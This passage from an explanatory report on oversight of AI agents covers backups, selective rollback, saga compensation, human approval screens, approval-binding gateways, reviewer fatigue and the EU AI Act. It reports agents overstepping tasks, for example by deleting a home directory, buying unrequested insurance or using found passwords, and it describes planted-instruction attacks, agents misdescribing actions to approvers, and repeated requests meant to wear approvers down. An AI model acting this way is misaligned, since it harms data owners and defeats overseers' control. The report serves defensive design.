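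Scheduled backups can run at most once an hour, so a deletion just before the next one loses nearly an hour of writes. A company can reduce the loss by making a manual backup before an agent starts a risky job. The backups exclude some kinds of table, as well as the account's users and roles. A restore creates a new table under a different name, which suits the theatre's second and third options but leaves staff to copy the data back.

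Snowflake ties a table's backups to the table's internal identity, not its name. If an agent deletes a table and creates another with the same name, the old backups survive, but the new table doesn't get any, so later work could go without backups until somebody notices. Backing up the whole database avoids this problem.

The lock is also irreversible. A company that locks too much data for too long has to pay for the storage until the lock expires, so applying locks is another permission to keep from agents. A lock can't help if the damage goes unnoticed for longer than the company keeps its backups, because by then every remaining copy contains the damage.

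Snowflake cites an independent assessment by Cohasset Associates. The assessment covers record-keeping rules for financial firms, so it is evidence that the backups stay intact, but not that a company can recover quickly from an agent's mistake.

### Agent Rewind and selective rollback

Rubrik, which sells backup and security software, introduced Agent Rewind in August 2025 to undo an agent's actions without disturbing anything else. Rubrik says the product records the agent's inputs, memory and tool calls, links each change to the prompt that led to it, and uses unalterable snapshots to reverse changes to files, databases, configurations and code. Dev Rishi, the company's head of AI, said in an interview with Smith (2026), published in *Rubrik Q&A*, that Agent Rewind could now reverse actions by Claude Code too.

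Rubrik describes the product inconsistently. In the original brief, it promises to undo "exactly the agent's impact". When Rubrik (2026) announced general availability of the platform that includes the product, it described a more modest feature that matches a harmful action with an earlier healthy snapshot and helps the customer restore from backup. For the theatre, the difference could be 33 bookings. A buyer should ask for a demonstration in which other people keep working after the agent's mistake.

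The demonstration should include a later change to the same data. Rubrik says that a rollback leaves "unrelated, valid changes" alone, but the second sale of a seat is valid and closely related to the deletion. Rubrik doesn't explain how it handles such cases, and its product documents include no measurements of how often selective rollback succeeds.

The product also needs a complete record of the agent's actions. NAND Research's *Rubrik Agent Rewind*, an analyst's note, explains that agents must expose their actions through an interface that the product can monitor. If an agent finds a password in a file and connects directly to a database, the record may be incomplete. Rishi concedes in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and other actions outside the customer's own systems are harder to undo.

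### When only compensation is left

The theatre can't fix three double-booked seats by restoring its data. For each seat, it can refund one customer or offer that customer a better seat on another night.

Software engineers have a standard method for reversing a long job, called a saga, which divides the job into steps and pairs each with an action that makes up for it. Suppose an agent arranges a school visit by reserving 30 seats, charging the school and booking a coach from another company. If no coach is available, the system works backwards, refunding the school and then releasing the seats. It has to save the payment number, the amount and the reservation number as each step runs so that it can do this.

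*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this method to agents and saves each step's inputs, outputs and context. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises it for relying on a language model to find the compensating action and fill in its details. The model could refund the wrong amount or the wrong school, creating another error to fix. Having ordinary code record the reverse operation when the agent acts is safer. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends this in IT Brew, describing scripts that create an "undo file" with the original state or the exact steps to restore it.

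Compensation is harder when several agents work at once. If another agent has already used the school's payment to order programmes from a printer, refunding the school leaves the theatre with the printer's bill. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. It also proposes sorting actions beforehand by whether they can be compensated for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group.

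It is difficult to classify tools correctly by how well their effects can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers this way, and classed 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. But when Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI model's help, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo than labelled. Their experiments also contradicted their label for Git's commit command, which they had classed as fully restorable. When they ran the documented undo during an unfinished merge, it restored the files but not Git's record of the merge.

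## How should blocking, human approval and rollback be combined?

Blocking rules can't account for what the user meant, people read only some of the approval requests they get, and rollback needs a saved earlier state. Each measure should therefore be used for the actions it handles best.

### A division of work

Guardrails should block some actions outright, whatever the user intends. For example, an agent fixing a login fault has no reason to delete a production database, so the guardrail should block the deletion without asking for human approval, because a tired reviewer might approve it.

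Most actions are routine, and the owner can easily reverse them. These should run without human approval once the guardrail has taken a snapshot and confirmed that the snapshot worked. If the snapshot fails, the guardrail should send the action to a person for approval.

The remaining actions have serious consequences, and whether they are right depends on what someone intended. A person, preferably the one who owns the data, should approve or reject them, and each action should wait until someone answers.

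The order matters. Reading a private key changes no file, so a guardrail that tested for recoverability first would let it run.

Some evidence supports applying automated rules before asking a person to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a monitor that tracks which files an agent built from which data and compares each proposed action with the user's restrictions. The researchers tested two agents in 120 runs each, using planted content to push them towards something the user had forbidden. Blocking whatever the monitor flagged, with no person involved, reduced the runs in which the agent took the forbidden action from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and repeated 24 templates many times, so this is weak evidence about real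 organisations.

The monitor can also return "unknown" when its records are incomplete, and the gate blocked those actions too. When the researchers withheld part of the records, the agent completed only 76.7% of its legitimate runs. They suggest sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. That seems worth the person's time, because they may be able to supply the missing fact.

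### Four actions

| Action | Refuse | Run without asking | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a temporary file | If the file is really outside the agent's temporary folder | Otherwise | Never |
| Delete a production database | If the agent has any other task | Never | If retiring that database is the task |
| Close 400 issues | If the account lacks a maintainer's rights | Never as a batch | Once, for the whole batch |
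| Send a payment | If the payee is not on the company's list | If it is small, regular and within a monthly total | Otherwise |

The temporary file is the easiest case, but the guardrail has to find the file's real location before it decides. A rule that compared that location with a folder the harness created for the session would have stopped Codex from deleting a home directory. Asking a person about every temporary file would create dozens of prompts and add little safety.

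A rule and a restricted credential should both block the agent from deleting the production database. When the company wants to retire that database, the database's owner should decide whether to allow the deletion, using a screen that shows when each application last connected. The owner can still be wrong, so the company should make a locked backup and delay the deletion.

Closing 400 issues is harder to classify, because each closure is routine but the batch may not be. The guardrail should hold the batch, save every issue's status, switch off notification emails and ask a maintainer to approve the whole batch once. She won't read 400 issues, but she can read a list of the reasons for closing them, with the number of issues under each, and open a random sample. If 40 of the closures are wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one. If only four are wrong, the chance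 is 19%. Checking a sample is therefore likely to reveal a mistaken reason that affects many issues but likely to miss a few isolated errors, which the maintainer can reverse later using the saved statuses.

Payments are hard to place in this division because the company may never get the money back, yet asking about every monthly electricity bill would waste the approver's attention. A rule can let small, regular payments through up to a set total, so the company risks a limited loss in return for fewer prompts. For any larger or unusual payment, a person should see the payee, the account number and the amount before approving it, and the guardrail should send exactly the payment they approved.

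### What the approval screen shows

An approval screen for closing one issue can't show the effect of closing 400. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* studies the same problem with files. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name doesn't reveal the raw rows.

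An approval screen designed by researchers quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and states the combined effect of the agent's steps in one sentence, such as that an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded steps behind that sentence, and must judge for herself whether the effect breaks the restriction.

Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media took part in a test of the design, with 20 assigned to each of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

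| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

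Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last two screens contained the same facts, so the difference between them is the effect of organising those facts. After adjustment, the new screen did 7.9 percentage points better, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it may not have helped at all. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. The analysis was exploratory and was not registered in advance.

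Reviewers with fuller screens also refused more legitimate requests. If one request in 100 were harmful and the rates for the best screen stayed the same, a reviewer would, on average, refuse about 14 legitimate requests and stop 0.76 harmful ones in every 100. The rates would probably change, because people who rarely see a harmful request tend to stop expecting one.

For the issue tracker, the study suggests telling the maintainer that 300 of the faults "did not recur in a test that ran a tenth of its cases". This is better than giving a list of issue numbers, even if the benefit of the exact layout is uncertain.

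### When users choose "ask"

Users could settle more cases in advance by writing rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 of the 113 participants did this before the agent's simulated day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Another 34 approved every action by hand, and 44 had an AI model review each action first. All the participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised the same 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance that nobody had requested.

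The participants' own rules gave the weakest protection, largely because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules, which postpone the decision until the agent acts. These rules sent 199 overreaching actions back to participants, who approved 133 of them. Another 15 overreaching actions ran under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked 31.

Every attempt to read private information in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them all without blocking anything the task required. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose that rule. Participants couldn't have known what would happen that day, and elsewhere "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the task required.

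The results for automatic review are a bigger problem for the division of work proposed here, because they show that sending the right cases to a person is not enough to stop overreach. The model could only allow an action or pass it to the participant. It allowed eight harmless actions and passed on ten, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% among those who had to review every action themselves.

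Some of those approvals may have been sensible. The study counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, even if the participant wanted it. For example, most people in every group approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Participants also had no real money or files at stake. It's unclear from the study why the people who wrote rules approved more overreach at the prompt, partly because they saw only the kinds of action they had asked to see. Only that group gained participants after the first round of recruitment, but the weaker protection also appeared among those recruited in the first round.

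Writing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once setup was included (129 seconds compared with 142). The study recommends that products show users how often an "ask" rule will interrupt them, and offer narrower rules, such as one for a single recipient, after repeated approvals. It also suggests that reversible actions could run after a short countdown that the user can cancel. A countdown would suit a small batch of issue closures but not a payment, because a user who is away can't stop the payment.

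### Approving one exact action

Approving an action carefully helps only if that same action then runs. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports an audit of ten programs for running agents. In four of the eight programs where the audit could test this, the action could change between approval and execution.

One gateway ensures that the tool call a user approves is the one that runs. It stores the exact call with all its arguments, builds the approval screen from the stored call instead of the agent's description, and has the user's phone sign a digital fingerprint of the call. The gateway then runs the stored call once. Changing the amount or recipient requires a new approval. European rules for remote payments similarly make the payer's code valid only for the amount and payee she saw.

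The tests consisted of 27,108 scripted trials and 609 cases from a benchmark of office-style tasks with planted instructions. The approvers were programs with assumed error rates, and no people took part. One program, for example, missed a changed name in an email address 20% of the time.

The main scripted test included four kinds of attack that take effect after approval. They always succeeded when the approval didn't name the action, and never succeeded against the full gateway. Most of this protection comes from the gateway's design and doesn't depend on how attentive the approver is.

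The screen's benefit depends on the approver. When the agent misdescribed its action, attacks succeeded in 54% of the benchmark cases if the approver had only the agent's description, and in 3% if it had the gateway's screen and compared that with the task. With an approver that believed the agent's explanation, attacks still succeeded in 54% of cases when the new screen was added. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. A product should therefore hide the agent's explanation by default or leave it out.

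Kodathala and colleagues also used 15 language models as approvers. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they read the agent's description and 98% when they read the gateway's screen. They also refused 16% of harmless requests on that screen, mostly because the researchers had put dummy text where a real message would be. Without the refusals caused by dummy text, the figure would be about 2%. These results don't measure how well human approvers would do.

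Signing on a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with confirming the same screen on the agent's computer. But the tests didn't include tampering with that computer's display, which is what a separate phone is meant to protect against. Even with binding and limits on the number of requests, an agent that sent many requests to get one approved succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

The researchers then varied which actions needed approval, assuming that each prompt makes a person more likely to approve the next one carelessly. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when no actions needed approval, 35% when all of them did, and 31% when the gateway asked only about amounts and new payees. In that last case, most of the successful attacks came from actions that ran without a prompt. The ranking of these policies changes with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation can't establish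 which is best.

### A thousand actions

To see how reviewer fatigue can affect the combined controls, suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. Rules block 6 of the harmful actions. A person is asked to approve 20 actions, including 2 harmful ones, and stops 1 of those 2. The guardrail lets the other 2 harmful actions run without human approval because it has classed them as recoverable.

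Three harmful actions therefore run (10 − 6 − 1 = 3). Rollback repairs the two that ran without a request for approval, leaving the one that the person approved as the only loss.

The company might respond by asking her about more actions. Suppose she now gets 200 requests instead of 20, including all 4 harmful actions that the rules missed. At 33 seconds each, the median for the best screen in the 80-person study, the requests would take her nearly two hours instead of 11 minutes, and she would probably read them less carefully.

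| | 20 requests, she stops 50% of harmful ones | 200 requests, she stops 25% | 200 requests, she stops 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions she receives | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful actions she stops | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Harmful actions that run | 3 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Repaired by rollback | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Losses that remain | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

In the middle column, she stops as many harmful actions as before, but the average number of permanent losses rises by half. A report that counted only blocked actions would show no change. The extra requests include two more harmful actions for her to catch, which rollback would have repaired anyway, and they draw her attention away from the two it can't repair. Even 10% isn't absurdly low, given that Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands.

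The extra requests would be more useful if the guardrail had sorted the actions badly. Suppose one of the two "recoverable" actions turns out to be permanent because last night's backup failed. With 20 requests, two losses remain. With 200, the expected number of losses is 3 × (1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of harmful actions she stops. The extra requests therefore reduce losses only if she stops more than a third of the harmful actions, and testing the backups would probably achieve more.

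The example treats all losses as equal and ignores the cost and disruption of repairs. A repair can involve days of disruption, as PocketOS found, so a company may reasonably want a person to approve some actions even when they are recoverable.

### Who may override a refusal

Rules that block six harmful actions will also block some legitimate ones, about ten if they wrongly block 1% of the other 990. The people who need that work done will look for a way round the guardrail, so the company should give them an official one.

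The agent should never be able to override a refusal. The user who started the session may reasonably override one that protects only her own files. But an engineer under pressure to finish a job is a poor judge of risks to other people, so the owner of a shared database should decide whether to override a refusal that protects it, and someone responsible for payments should decide when the refusal protects customers' money.

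An action in the "never allowed" group needs a stricter procedure. Adding a "run anyway" button to the refusal turns the rule into an "ask" rule, and participants approved two thirds of the overreach that their own "ask" rules sent them. To allow the action, whoever maintains the rule should have to change it, preferably with a second person's agreement. In an emergency, an on-call engineer could change it alone, as long as someone else reviews the change the next day.

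An override should cover one exact action, work once and expire soon. Single use is a safer default than "allow similar", an option in the gateway tested by Kodathala and colleagues that fixes the recipient and caps the amount and the number of uses. With a simulated approver that usually noticed changes, this option cut the success rate of attempts to redirect a later action from 20% to zero. With one that often approved without reading, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval covered several actions.

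Each party should be responsible for what it controls. The person who approves an action is responsible for that decision if she had the relevant facts, enough time and the authority to refuse. The company is responsible for how many requests she gets, what the screen shows, which actions run without approval and whether the backups work. If it sends her 200 raw commands a day, it can't fairly blame her for missing a harmful one. The guardrail's supplier is responsible for the product working as promised, including running only the action she approved. Contracts and local law may divide legal liability differently.

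Settling such a dispute requires good records, but Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the ten programs they audited produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. A signature from the user's phone would help by showing exactly which action the phone signed, but it wouldn't prove that the user saw that action, since a compromised web page could display one action and have the phone sign another.

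### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. There are two groups of these systems. The first covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The second covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, while one that maintains a shop's database probably wouldn't.

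The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system, the company that supplies it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

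Article 14 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so sending people only the consequential ones seems compatible with it. It requires two people to separately confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions.

Stopping an agent in a safe state may require finishing or undoing a partly completed task. If someone interrupts it after it has charged a customer but before it has booked the ticket, the system has to finish the booking or refund the charge.

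The European Commission's *Article 26* also lists duties for the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

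*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises how the Act divides responsibility for automation bias, arguing that its focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes. The 200 requests a day are one such context. The deployer sets that workload, and a reviewer who understands automation bias still has to get through it. Article 26 requires the deployer to give her the necessary support but doesn't limit how many decisions she can be asked to make.

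None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
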